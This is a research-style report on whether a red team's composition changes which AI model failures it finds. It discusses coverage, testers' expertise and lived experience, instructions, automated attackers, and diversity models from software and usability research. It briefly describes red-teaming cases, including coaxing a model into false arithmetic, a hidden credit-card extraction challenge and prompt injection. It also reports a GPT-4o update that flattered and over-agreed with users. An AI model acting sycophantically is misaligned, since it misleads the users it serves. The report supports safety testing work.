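# Does Who Is on a Red Team Change Which AI Failures It Finds?

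## What red teams do and what it means to cover a model's failures

AI red teaming means trying to make an AI model misbehave so that its developer can find the failures and fix them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as a systematic search for "vulnerabilities, limitations, or potential for misuse", which in practice often means a search for inputs that bring out undesirable behaviour. The people who write those inputs are called red teamers. The name comes from war games, in which a red team played the enemy to test a plan. People in computer security later adopted it for simulated break-ins, as Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues recount in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026).

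Red teaming a chatbot can be as simple as talking to it. In August 2023, about 2,200 people tried it at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, with 50 minutes each at a laptop. One student, Kennedy Mays, got a model to state that 9 + 10 = 21. According to The Star's *Hackers trick AI with ‘bad math’ to expose flaws* (2023), the model first gave the sum as an "inside joke" between them, then several prompts later gave it without qualification.

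Red teamers also play ordinary users who mean no harm. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team asked an image generator for scenes such as a secretary talking to a boss, without giving anyone's gender. The team ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand to see whether the generator relied on stereotypes. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful output is probably worse when a well-meaning user stumbles on it than when someone works to get it.

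A benchmark is a different kind of test, with a fixed set of questions and a fixed way of scoring the answers. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues note in *Reality Check* (2025) that most benchmarks for generative models score single questions and answers, and that their results usually appear on leaderboards. Models are easy to compare this way because they all face the same questions, but Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a benchmark measures only harms that somebody has already thought of. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues report in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2024) that red teamers testing GPT-4o, a model that can hold a spoken conversation, found that it sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice. A developer has to know that such a fault exists before it can write a test for it, and OpenAI built automated tests from the finding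 afterwards.

A benchmark, once written, should give much the same score whoever runs it, but what a red team finds depends on what its members think to try. Developers therefore care about who is on the team, or its composition. At DEF CON, Michael Sellitto of the AI company Anthropic told a reporter that even a company with a large in-house evaluation team needs "a diverse and broad group of people with different backgrounds". Many developers say something similar. Whether they are right is an empirical question, but it is hard to answer because people take part in red teaming at several points.

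### Where a failure can get lost

A developer learns of a failure only after someone has looked in the right area, gotten the model to produce the bad output, recognized that the output is bad, and written it up.

A red team first chooses what to test. Microsoft's team starts with the real-world damage a product could do and works back to the ways of causing it. At OpenAI, according to Ahmad and colleagues, internal staff usually set the first priorities, and outside testers then refine or widen them. The choice can depend heavily on who makes it. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* follows Carlos Moreno, who leads an arts nonprofit in Tulsa and came to DEF CON worried about students in Oklahoma. The state had restricted how schools may teach about race, and he expected students to take their questions to chatbots. He asked a model about William H. Murray, a major figure in Oklahoma's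 early history. The answer praised Murray's supposed support of Native Americans and left out his part in passing Jim Crow laws. A general list of test topics drawn up in California would probably not include Murray.

Instructions further limit which harms an exercise can reveal, so *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) calls risk coverage "a design decision rather than a discovery".

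The skill needed to elicit the output does not seem to be ordinary hacking skill. A security researcher with 20 years of hacking competitions behind him told CyberScoop that he was often stumped at DEF CON, while an 11-year-old got a model to give detailed directions to a volcano that does not exist. Another participant compared the task to running a con. Language also matters. Andreas Haupt, a doctoral student and native German speaker, gave models the same prompts in English and German and found them more likely to state falsehoods confidently in German. These are anecdotes from one weekend, but they show how a tester's background could affect this step separately from the choice of topic.

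Then someone has to recognise the failure. The rater, who judges the output, may or may not be the red teamer who obtained it. Moreno's answer about Murray would have looked fine to a rater who had never heard of him. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that in medicine and cybersecurity, neither their own team nor a language model acting as judge could always assess the risk, so they had to call in specialists. *STAR* (2024), a red-teaming method built around the identities of testers and raters, extends expertise to include lived experience, the knowledge a person has from belonging to the group an output is about.

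Raters with all the relevant facts can still disagree about what counts as a failure. One DEF CON challenge asked participants to make a model say that one group of people is less valuable than another. A participant got a model to say that doctors have more value than other professions, and the experts on hand disagreed about whether that was a failure.

The last step is the report. OpenAI asks its red teamers to record the prompt, the output, the category of the problem, a risk level and their reasons for that level. A finding that fits no category can be lost here. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o that turned out to be sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI later acknowledged that some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but some were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged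 sycophancy. Automated tests before the release had generally looked good.

A rough calculation shows why a team's composition matters. Suppose a team has an 80% chance of getting each of the four steps right for a particular failure, given that the earlier steps went right. The chance that the failure reaches the developer is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. If another team's attackers always elicit the output but recognise it as a failure only one time in ten, and the other two steps stay at 80%, the chance is 0.8 × 1 × 0.1 × 0.8, or about 6%. Better attackers would not raise that second team's chance, but a single rater with the right knowledge might.

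The phrase "a diverse red team" is ambiguous because the people who write the prompts may not be the people who judge the results. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that some give participants only the job of prompting, while others set up separate roles for prompting, judging and reporting. An organisation can recruit red teamers from thirty countries and still have five colleagues in one office decide which findings count.

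### Coverage and attack success rate

The most common measure in this field is the attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the fraction of attacks that a human or automated judge counts as having brought out undesirable behaviour. It is easy to compute, but it is the wrong measure here because it doesn't show which failures the attacks found.

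The right measure is coverage, the share of a model's failures that at least one tester finds and reports. Where someone can assign weights, more important failures count for more. Suppose a model has 50 distinct failures and two teams make 100 attempts each. Team A succeeds 90 times but finds the same failure each time in different words, so its attack success rate is 90% and its coverage is 2% (1 in 50). Team B succeeds only 20 times but finds 15 different failures, so its success rate is 20% and its coverage is 30% (15 in 50). A developer who looked only at success rates would hire Team A, even though Team B found far more of the model's failures.

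Weighting failures by severity can change the comparison again. If the one failure Team A found is grave enough to count for 20 ordinary ones, and Team B missed it, the total weight is 69. Team A then covers 20/69, or 29%, and Team B covers 15/69, or 22%, even though Team B found more failures.

Team A is more realistic than it may look, because anyone rewarded for successes has a reason to repeat whatever worked. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, studied this tendency in automated red teaming, where an attacking model learns from a reward for each successful attack. Attacks that closely resembled earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than attacks that resembled earlier failures, so training kept favouring attacks like those that had already worked. By the twelfth round, a measure of how much variety the attacks retained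 was 0.496 against an unchanging target and 0.891 against a target that trained alongside the attacker, though the attacks later became less varied there too. People behave in much the same way, judging by a case that Feffer, Sinha and colleagues cite in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), in which testers short of time kept returning to one risk area because harmful outputs were easy to produce there.

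Nobody can calculate coverage for a real model, because nobody has the full list of its failures, as we did for the 50 in the toy example. Researchers instead use substitutes, such as the number of distinct failures found or the number of risk categories with at least one finding. These numbers depend on how finely researchers sort the results, so Team B's 15 failures might become four under a coarser scheme.

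Practitioners also use "coverage" to refer to inputs. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners who build or reuse red-teaming datasets, and 20 of them thought of the work as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts. For one of them, coverage meant covering "the whole space of possible queries". Several interviewees noted that a dataset can appear to cover a lot even when its prompts differ by only a few words. Even varied prompts may all lead to the same failure. From here on, this report uses "coverage" to mean coverage of failures.

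Attack success rates are also hard to compare. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a comparison makes sense only if the two rates estimate comparable quantities and the measurements are valid, and that published comparisons often fail to meet these conditions. One problem is that some studies count a single try per attack, while others take the best result of many. An attack that works 5% of the time on a single try will work at least once in 50 tries about 92% of the time, with no change in the attack or the model.

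Comparisons between differently composed teams also depend on who judges the outputs, and no design completely avoids the two problems this creates. If each team judges its own outputs, the team that reports more failures may just have a looser standard. A common panel would apply one standard to both teams, but it may reject failures that only members of one team know enough to recognise.

### Kinds of difference between testers

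Researchers who study work teams commonly separate three kinds of diversity. Demographic diversity covers differences in traits such as gender, age, ethnicity and nationality. Job-related diversity covers differences in job function, professional background or tenure (time in the job or organisation). Cognitive diversity covers differences in education, values, personality or ways of thinking.

These categories only partly fit red-teaming practice. Ahmad and colleagues list professional background, education level, gender, age, geographic location and languages spoken as ways a team might vary. Professional background is job-related, gender and age are demographic, and education is cognitive. Location and language do not clearly belong to any category, though they may well have a large effect on which failures a tester can find.

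A group can be mixed in one respect and uniform in another. The 22 practitioners in the study by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues lived in eight countries on three continents, but all of them had a background in computer science, and 15 were doctoral students. In real teams, different kinds of diversity also tend to occur together. A nurse from Lagos and a programmer from Seattle differ in profession, nationality and probably much else, so if the nurse finds something the programmer missed, we can't tell from that alone which difference explains it.

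Much of the evidence on diverse teams consists of correlations. A correlation, written r, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relation. It ranges from −1 (one falls steadily as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (they rise together steadily). The square of r is the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.5 accounts for 25% of the variation and a correlation of 0.1 accounts for 1%.

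A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies of the same relationship into one average, usually giving more weight to the larger or more precise studies. It also estimates how much the true relationship varies between settings, which can matter as much as the average.

### The question

Suppose two red teams are the same size and have the same time, instructions and access to the model, but different members. Would they report different failures, and would one team report more?

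The conditions are there because real exercises differ in all of these respects at once. In the review by Feffer and colleagues, time limits ran from thirty minutes to two weeks, and instructions ranged from a bare request to "make the AI behave badly" to a named risk area with its own list of subcategories. OpenAI has given some testers early versions of a model without safety measures and others the finished product, and an early version may show failures that the finished product no longer has. If a diverse team with two weeks and a model without safety measures finds more than a uniform team with an afternoon and the finished product, the comparison doesn't show whether diversity helped, because time and access also differed.

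Two red teams can find different failures without either team being better. Suppose each reports 15 equally serious failures, with only five in common. Replacing one team with the other would leave the developer with the same number of failures found, while hiring both would raise it to 25.

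## Four views on who should test a model

A developer that can afford one more improvement to its red team might recruit people the model is likely to stereotype, hire a physician, rewrite the team's instructions, or pay for another million automated attempts. Each option has defenders, who disagree partly about facts and partly about what red teaming is for.

### Testers who live with the harm

In South Korea, *jibangdae* is a derogatory word for universities outside the Seoul area. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports that employers often screen out graduates of these universities, or rate them below graduates of elite universities for identical work. Admission to an elite university depends partly on family income and where an applicant grew up, and some students who qualify turn it down because they lack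 money or have family obligations. The prejudice can still pass for a fair judgment of merit, because in principle anyone can earn a place by studying.

Suppose a chatbot advises a graduate of a regional university to apply only to small local firms. A graduate who has heard the same thing from recruiters might recognise the stereotype at once, while an outsider might read it as realistic career advice.

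The general argument is that some harmful outputs look neutral or even kind, and noticing them takes detailed knowledge of how a prejudice shows itself. People gain that knowledge mostly by experiencing the prejudice, so, the argument goes, a team without such people will miss these failures, however skilled or patient it is. The argument's weak point is its claim that the knowledge comes mostly from experience. If a good briefing could teach other testers what to look for, a developer would have less reason to recruit people who have experienced the prejudice.

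*STAR* extends the argument from recognising failures to provoking them. People tend to draw on their own experience when they attack a model, so a team of similar people will miss some failures. Members of a group also know the insults and clichés that others use against them, so their attacks may resemble a real malicious user's more closely than an outsider's would. Insiders could still be better at judging failures without being better at provoking them.

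Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Going PLACES*, apply the same reasoning to place and language. When they prepared students in Nigeria to test image generators, some flagged a picture of a cat's eye as harmful because of a local association between cats and witchcraft, which a tester elsewhere would not make. Rastogi and colleagues argue that developers have set their safety standards largely by Western norms, and that collecting more prompts from the same kinds of people won't correct this. They leave open what a developer should do about an image that is considered harmful in only some places.

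Local knowledge can also help testers find gaps in a model's information. At DEF CON, a community college student who used the name GNAReddy asked a model about the small Indian town she came from and got only a general answer. She could tell immediately that the model had no information about the place.

### Testers who know the field

The case for specialists is easiest to see in medicine, where someone who doesn't know the right dose can't spot a wrong one in a fluent paragraph. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people involved in red teaming. One of them, Paras, worried less about a medical AI system producing swear words than about it giving wrong advice, and he said he would need medical experts to tell him when advice was wrong.

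Specialists may also be better at choosing what to ask. Roxana, a physician who also works in machine learning, told the interviewers that she had seen many papers in which models did well on questions from the US medical licensing exam. She thought such questions did not really reflect the practice of medicine. Someone who treats patients knows where a model might help and how it might fail. She had also read papers on medical AI in which the task made no sense because no doctor had helped design it.

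Ahmad and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, also argue that some risks require specific knowledge both to test for and to verify. OpenAI asked scientists, for example, to help assess how well its o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments. On this view, a developer should first work out who might cause which harm, then recruit people who understand that harm, whether or not the resulting team resembles the general public.

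If coverage gives more weight to severe failures, one biologist who finds a dangerous capability may add more coverage than a large crowd that finds hundreds of rude answers.

Some practitioners think knowledge of AI and of testing matters most in a tester. Zhì, whom Singh and colleagues also interviewed, was annoyed that organisers recruit people with no training in testing and then treat their results as valid. In Zhì's view, security testers learn a method, and developers learn little from people who lack one.

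The main objection is that a developer has to know which fields matter before it can hire experts in them. A threat model, meaning an account of who might cause what damage and how, contains only the dangers somebody has already imagined. David, who audits algorithms, asked how anyone could know that a set of experts covers all the issues that matter. Grace, who also audits algorithms, doubted that expertise makes testing realistic at all. A company that fears hackers needs people who think like hackers, but anybody can use a chatbot, and she felt that experts like her were less representative of its users than most people.

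Singh and colleagues treat lived experience as a third kind of expertise, alongside knowledge of AI and knowledge of a field, and *STAR* recruits medical professionals and fact-checkers as well as members of the groups under attack. The two camps therefore agree that knowledge matters but disagree about which kind red teams most lack, and a developer with a limited budget has to choose which kind to recruit for.

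### Instructions and pay

The organisers of the DEF CON exercise fixed its 21 challenges in advance, so a more varied crowd would have faced the same ones. Friedler, Singh and colleagues, in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, point out that fixing the challenges ruled out finding "unknown unknowns", the failures nobody had thought to look for. More than 2,000 of the submissions went to a single challenge, making a model reveal a hidden credit card number.

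Pay can narrow a search just as much. Anthropic once gave crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, very open instructions to make a model behave badly. Singh and colleagues recount that some of them wrote a template asking for a term that starts with a given letter and insults a given group, then kept changing the letter and the group without considering whether the attack was useful. This let them finish more tasks and earn more, an incentive that workers of any background would have had.

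Those who put design first argue from cases like these that all testers tend to look where the instructions direct them and repeat what they are paid for. They therefore expect changing a team's brief to affect which failures it finds much more than changing its members would. Instructions are also much easier to change than the people on a team. Feffer and colleagues conclude that finding few harms of some kind is evidence about an exercise's instructions as well as about the model.

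Their own experiment can't show that instructions matter more than people, because its attackers were language models and the researchers held the attacker's expertise fixed. They also count participants' expertise among the thirteen ways exercises differ, so in a broad sense team composition is part of the design.

Some of the strongest evidence that design matters may also support the case for diverse testers. Pravin, who works on responsible AI in industry, objected to giving crowdworkers the developer's definition of harm, because it "erases their own values". If he is right, a company can recruit a varied team and then lose the benefit by telling its members what counts as harm. But testers without a list of harms may miss well-known ones. Paras liked lists for that reason, though he had noticed that testers rely on them even when organisers encourage them to look further.

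The argument can also apply to studies of local testers. Rastogi and colleagues urged their participants to build prompts from local metaphors and cultural symbols. Someone who puts design first would ask how much of what the students found came from that advice and how much from who they were.

### Automated testers

OpenAI's red teaming was mostly manual at first, but its *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) defines the practice as using "people or AI" to explore a system's risks. OpenAI later built GPT-Red, which attacks the company's own models and makes far more attempts than a human team could, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026).

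If red teaming is a search through possible prompts, more attempts should find more failures. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 causes a certain failure. Fifty people who write 100 prompts each, more or less at random, have about a 39% chance of finding it. A program that tries a million prompts is almost certain to find it.

Background knowledge helps human testers, but perhaps not enough. If a tester with the right experience would hit the failure once in every 100 prompts, they have about a 63% chance of finding it in 100 prompts, which is higher than the combined chance of the other fifty testers but still lower than the program's. On this view, the choice of which fifty people to invite affects only a small part of a company's coverage, and people are most useful for setting the program's goals and checking its results.

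The calculation assumes that the program's prompts sometimes touch the right subject and that something recognises the failure when it appears. If either assumption is false, more attempts don't help. GPT-Red looks for prompt injection, in which an attacker disguises malicious instructions as legitimate input. A developer can often check automatically whether such an attack worked, for example by seeing whether the model revealed a password. Condescending career advice is harder to check for automatically. Singh and colleagues also warn that the models in automated systems carry biases, such as linking negative words with terms like "Black" or "Muslim", and may therefore misjudge outputs of this kind.

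Emily, an AI safety practitioner, told the same researchers in October 2023 that she doubted AI testers would ever match the coverage people provide. The models available as testers were far weaker then, so her doubt needs checking against current systems. OpenAI has continued to use both human and AI testers. Ahmad and colleagues describe manual and automated testing as useful for different purposes, and add that the value of each shifts as models become better testers. They do not go as far as claiming that who is on the human team matters only slightly.

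### The argument from legitimacy

All four views treat testers as a means of finding failures. Singh and colleagues, in a joint report from the research institute Data & Society and the nonprofit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, also defend public participation for another reason.

They first point out that calling an output a failure requires judging how a model should behave. Nearly everyone agrees that a model should not leak private information, but people disagree far more about fairness. In February 2024, Google's Gemini depicted Nazi-era German soldiers as people of several races, apparently because a hidden step added words about diversity to users' prompts. Google had meant to stop the model from showing every chief executive as a white man. The public argument that followed was partly about whether a model should correct historical bias at all, a question that better testing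 could not have settled.

A few companies now settle such questions for users all over the world. If people are entitled to a say in the rules they live under, then the people affected by a model's behaviour should help decide what counts as a failure, even if they find nothing the developer would have missed. Singh and colleagues draw here on the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought conflicts of interest are normal and that democracy exists to bring them into the open. Kim and colleagues likewise call the choice of testers a matter of representation and authority. *STAR* gives a narrower version of the argument, in which members of a group should have priority in judging what offends that group.

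Evidence on coverage can't refute the legitimacy argument. If a perfect trial found that a team drawn from affected groups and a team of company engineers reported exactly the same 15 failures, it would show that the first team added nothing to coverage, but it wouldn't settle who is entitled to decide. Similarly, showing that a panel of experts would have picked the same winner doesn't refute the case for elections. To count failures, the trial would also need a standard for what qualifies as one, and whoever supplied that standard would already have answered the question of who is entitled to decide.

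For the same reason, the argument does not support the claim that diverse teams find more failures. Ahmad and colleagues and Friedler and colleagues also appeal to public trust, which is a separate argument. A survey could test whether outside testers increase trust in the results.

Other objections do concern legitimacy. Samantha, an expert on AI risk who helped to organise a public exercise, thought that the public does not want to be involved in the details of design and just wants protection. It is also unclear who may speak for a group whose members disagree. People who do take part may have little influence. David never learned whether the company he tested for had changed anything because of his findings, and some contractors kept quiet about problems because they feared that their confidentiality agreements would later stop them from speaking publicly. Singh and colleagues themselves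 consider prompting a finished model a very narrow form of participation. By their standard, a company could have a very diverse red team and still give affected people no real say.

### Where the views disagree about facts

Leaving legitimacy aside, evidence could settle much of the dispute. The disagreements come down to these questions:

- Do testers with different backgrounds find different failures, or mostly the same ones?
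- Are members of a group better than outsiders at provoking failures that concern the group, or do they only judge the outputs differently?
- Do testers from other places, or working in other languages, find failures that a well-briefed outsider would miss?
- In medicine, biology and security, which failures can only a specialist provoke, and which can only a specialist recognise?
- If the testers stay the same and the instructions or the pay change, do the findings change more than they would if the instructions stayed the same and the testers changed?
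- Does it matter whether testers work alone or discuss their findings, and does the answer depend on how different they are?
- After a program has made as many attempts as a developer can afford, which failures are left for people to find, and does it matter which people look?

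## How overlap between testers determines what a team misses

A tester adds to a team only the failures that everyone else on it misses, so even a very good tester may add little if the others find the same failures. Researchers in software reliability, group problem solving and usability worked out most of the relevant theory between the 1980s and the 2000s. It applies most directly to testers who work alone and pool their findings afterwards.

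### A model of separate testers

A tester has some chance p of finding and reporting a particular failure in a given amount of time. p covers every step from choosing the topic to writing the report, so it is zero if the tester would always fail at even one of them. A tester's detection profile is the list of these chances, one for each failure.

A team misses a failure only if every member misses it. When testers work separately, one tester's luck with a failure doesn't affect another's, so their chances of missing it multiply. For failure i and a team of n testers:

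chance that the team finds failure i = 1 − (1 − pᵢ₁) × (1 − pᵢ₂) × … × (1 − pᵢₙ)

If one tester has a 50% chance and another has a 10% chance, both miss the failure 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% of the time, and the team finds it 55% of the time. Coverage is the average of these chances over all the model's failures, where wᵢ is the importance of failure i:

expected coverage = Σ wᵢ × (chance that the team finds failure i) ÷ Σ wᵢ

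Neither formula includes a tester's gender, nationality or profession, so in this model these traits matter only if they change what the tester is likely to find.

Take a model with 100 equally important failures, 50 of kind X and 50 of kind Y. Kind X might be stereotypes and kind Y bad medical advice. A generalist has a 0.3 chance of finding each failure. An X specialist has a 0.5 chance with each X failure and 0.1 with each Y failure, and a Y specialist has the reverse. Each of these testers finds 30 failures on average when working alone, so a developer who ranked them by individual results would see no difference. In teams, the average number of failures found is as follows:

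| Team | 1 tester | 2 testers | 4 testers | 10 testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X specialists only | 30 | 47 | 64.1 | 82.5 |
| Generalists only | 30 | 51 | 76.0 | 97.2 |
| Half X specialists, half Y specialists | 30 | 55 | 79.8 | 98.2 |

The mixed pair does best because its members differ in their chance of missing each failure. Two generalists each have a 0.7 chance of missing a given failure, so the chance that both miss it is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. An X specialist and a Y specialist also average 0.7, but their individual chances are 0.5 and 0.9, so the chance that both miss it is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The product of numbers with a fixed average is largest when they are all equal, so unequal testers find more failures than equal ones if their average chance of missing each failure is the same.

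Two X specialists often find the same failures because they are strong on the same kind, and a given failure of kind Y gets past both of them 81% of the time. Copies of an uneven tester therefore find fewer failures than copies of a tester with the same average who is equally good at both kinds.

A weaker tester can be as useful to a team as a stronger one. A candidate with a 0.05 chance of finding each X failure and a 0.35 chance of finding each Y failure would find only 20 failures alone. Paired with an X specialist, this candidate would bring the team's total to 47, the same total as a second X specialist would. If the developer already had ten X specialists, the candidate would add about 6 failures and another X specialist fewer than 2, because the ten would have found nearly all the X failures but missed 17 of the Y failures.

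This gives a general rule for choosing the next tester. A candidate's value to the team is the chance that the current team has missed a failure times the candidate's chance of finding it, added up over all failures. Nobody knows these probabilities for a real model, but the rule shows why a candidate's individual score can mislead.

The advantage of a mixed team over a team of generalists shrinks as both grow, from four failures with two testers to one failure with ten. A team of X specialists stays far behind. Adding testers can make up for a low chance of finding a failure, but not for a chance of zero. If there are also ten failures of a kind Z that nobody on the team would recognise, the team can never find more than 100 of the 110 failures, or 91%, however many similar testers join. The same limit applies if a single panel must approve every finding and can't recognise kind Z, even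 when some of the testers can.

### Diverse fault detection in software

The chances of missing a failure can be multiplied for one failure at a time. Multiplying team averages instead is a mistake, and engineers made a similar one with safety-critical software. Some systems run several versions of a program, written by separate teams, and take a majority vote. If each version fails on 1% of inputs and the failures are independent, two versions should fail together on 0.01%.

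Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that working separately does not justify this calculation. They defined an input's difficulty as the proportion of programmers whose version would fail on it. Two separately written versions fail independently on a randomly chosen input only if all inputs are equally difficult. Otherwise, the chance that both fail is the variance in difficulty across inputs plus the square of the average difficulty. Suppose 2% of inputs each cause half of all programmers' versions to fail, and the rest cause no failures. Each version then fails on 1% of inputs on average, but two versions fail together on 0.5%, fifty times the rate expected under independence.

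When one flight-control program fails, the plane was probably doing something difficult, such as landing in wind shear, so another program given the same input is more likely to fail too.

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the same reasoning to people and methods that look for faults in a single program. If A and B are two methods, then:

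chance that both miss a fault = (A's average chance of missing) × (B's average chance of missing) + covariance

The covariance is positive when faults that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B, and negative when they tend to be easy for B. If the developer uses A twice, the covariance is A's variance, which can't be negative. Repeating a method therefore never does better than independence, and it does worse whenever some faults are harder for that method than others. In the example with kinds X and Y, any pair would miss 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the failures if its misses were independent. Two X specialists have a covariance of +0.04 and miss 53 failures, while one specialist of each kind has a covariance of −0.04 and misses 45.

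Littlewood and colleagues also proved that if A and B differ, and using A twice is as good as using B twice, then using each once is better than using either one twice. With more than two methods, and under similar assumptions, a developer should spread its effort over them as evenly as possible. The results hold when each fault counts in proportion to how often it makes the program fail in use, so they also apply to coverage weighted by importance.

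They illustrated the model with an experiment on railway signalling. Psychologists recruited 88 computer science students and trained half of them to check code and half to test how a program behaves. Each student then examined two simulated signalling programs, each with eight planted faults. After exclusions, 27 checkers and 36 testers remained. Some faults were far easier for one group to find. In the second program, 15% of checkers and 94% of testers missed one fault, while 81% of checkers and 28% of testers missed another.

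From these individual results, Littlewood and colleagues calculated what pairs would miss. In the second program, two checkers would leave 25.3% of the faults unfound, two testers 32.9%, and one of each 17.9%. Multiplying the two groups' average miss rates would have given 21.7% for the mixed pair. In the first program, the covariance was slightly positive, but the mixed pair still did best, leaving 19.9%, compared with 23.5% for two checkers and 28.2% for two testers. Each program had only eight faults, so the exact percentages shouldn't be expected to hold elsewhere.

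The students all came from the same field, and the experiment created differences among them through training. A developer might therefore create useful differences among its testers by teaching them different methods, without changing whom it recruits.

Adding a different kind of tester doesn't always help a team more than adding a similar one. If the weak candidate from the earlier example had a 0.30 chance on Y failures instead of 0.35, pairing them with an X specialist would bring the team to about 45 failures found, two fewer than with a second X specialist. Littlewood and colleagues found a similar result for a hypothetical new program with more of the faults that checkers tend to miss. Two testers would leave 19.2% of its faults undetected, and a mixed pair would leave 19.4%. That calculation treated all faults of one type as equally hard to find, which overstates the benefit of repeating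 a method, so the mixed pair might actually miss fewer faults.

### Can diversity beat ability?

Hong and Page (2004) argued in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* that a random group drawn from a pool of capable problem solvers can beat a group of the best individuals in that pool.

Their main evidence is a computer simulation. It has a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100, and simple programs called agents that search for high values. An agent consists of three different step lengths between 1 and 12, in a fixed order, such as 1, 4, 11. That agent checks the point 1 step ahead, then 4, then 11, and moves whenever it finds a higher value. It stops when none of its three steps leads to a higher value. Agents in a group take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until none of them can improve on the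 result.

Over 50 trials, groups of the ten best agents reached an average value of 92.56, and groups of ten random agents reached 94.53. The best agents tended to use similar steps, so they got stuck at the same points. A group gets stuck only where all its members would, much as a red team misses a failure only if every tester misses it.

However, the agents differed little in ability. In one typical run, the best agent scored 87.3 alone and the worst scored 84.3, so randomly chosen agents were nearly as able as the best ones. Red teamers could easily vary more in ability than these agents did.

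Hong and Page also offered a theorem as the logic behind the simulation. It assumes that no agent can always find the best point, and that wherever one agent gets stuck short of it, some other agent can improve. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected to both the theorem and the simulation. She showed that the theorem is false as stated, because it fails when different points can have the same value, and argued that the corrected version is trivial.

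Thompson's illustration starts with six agents and allows unlimited copies of each. Fifty agents drawn at random will almost certainly include all six, and the theorem's assumptions guarantee that all six together find the best point. Picking the best fifty from 10,000 random draws will almost certainly produce fifty copies of the single best agent, which do no better than one copy. The random group does better because it contains every available method. An employer can't hire fifty exact copies of its best applicant, so she concluded that the theorem has no bearing on hiring.

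She also reran the simulation with groups chosen for maximum diversity, reasoning that they should do even better than the random groups if diversity explained the random groups' success. The maximally diverse groups did worse than the median of 200 random groups. In her view, the simulation showed the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists already knew about.

Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) report in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* that a condition about ties repairs the theorem. They also report that later work answered the objection about randomness by finding diverse groups that regularly beat random ones. When they repeated the simulation with groups of nine, the random group won in 97.6% of 1,000 runs.

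Their own criticism is that the "best" agents had mostly been lucky. Because the values on the ring are random, an agent that does well on one ring has no advantage on the next. All nine of the best agents on one ring used the steps 4 and 12, but none of the nine best on either of the next two rings used those steps. Grim and colleagues then made neighbouring points resemble each other, so that success on one ring could predict success on another. With this change, groups of the best agents usually beat the more diverse groups. The outcome also depended on how the agents worked together and how many step lengths were available.

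Others doubt that these models can settle the matter. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicates and analyses them, and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that the models give no reliable evidence of when. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) changes the assumptions and derives a theorem that ability beats diversity.

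The simulation is an imperfect analogy for red teaming because its agents look for one high point, while a red team wants to find as many failures as it can. The multiplication model, in which ability and difference both count, fits that aim better. Hong and Page modelled differences in how people represent a problem and search for solutions, not differences in identity. They thought the two kinds of difference might well go together, but warned that groups with diverse identities often have more conflict and communicate less well.

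### How little usability evaluators agree

Researchers have often measured how much evaluators overlap in the problems they find during usability testing. An evaluator watches users try a product, or checks it against a list of design principles, and writes down the problems. As in red teaming, nobody has a complete list of problems to check the results against.

*The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests* (Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, 1998) describes a study in which four evaluators watched the same four videotaped sessions. Together they found 93 problems, but only 20% of these appeared on all four evaluators' lists, and 46% appeared on just one. They agreed more about severe problems, with 41% appearing on all four lists and 22% on just one.

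Researchers call this the evaluator effect. Hertzum and Jacobsen reviewed eleven studies in *The evaluator effect* (2003, first published in 2001) and found that average agreement between two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%. The effect appeared among both novice and experienced evaluators, and for both severe and cosmetic problems.

Agreement here usually means the number of problems both evaluators found divided by the number at least one found. Sauro's *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* collected 33 such results, with a median of 27%. In one of the lowest, four professional teams evaluated a calendar program and reported 162 problems, only one of which was found by all four. Median agreement was 59% where evaluators had watched the same users, though that is based on only nine results. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from evaluators having seen different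 things happen, as red teamers also do when they write their own prompts.

More recent work with professionals gives similar results. Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen (2014), in *What you get is what you see*, had 19 experienced evaluators analyse recorded sessions, nine on one set and ten on another. On average, an evaluator reported about a third of the problems their group found. For problems that at least one evaluator rated critical or serious, the share was 50% in one group and 40% in the other. Of the problems that several evaluators reported, between 24% and 30% were rated critical by one and minor by another, so any severity weights in a coverage calculation would depend on who supplied them.

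Chance alone can produce low agreement, so these results don't necessarily show that evaluators look for different things. If two evaluators independently have the same chance p of finding each problem, both are expected to find p² of the problems, and at least one is expected to find 2p − p². Agreement is the first share divided by the second, or about p ÷ (2 − p), which is only 18% when p = 0.31.

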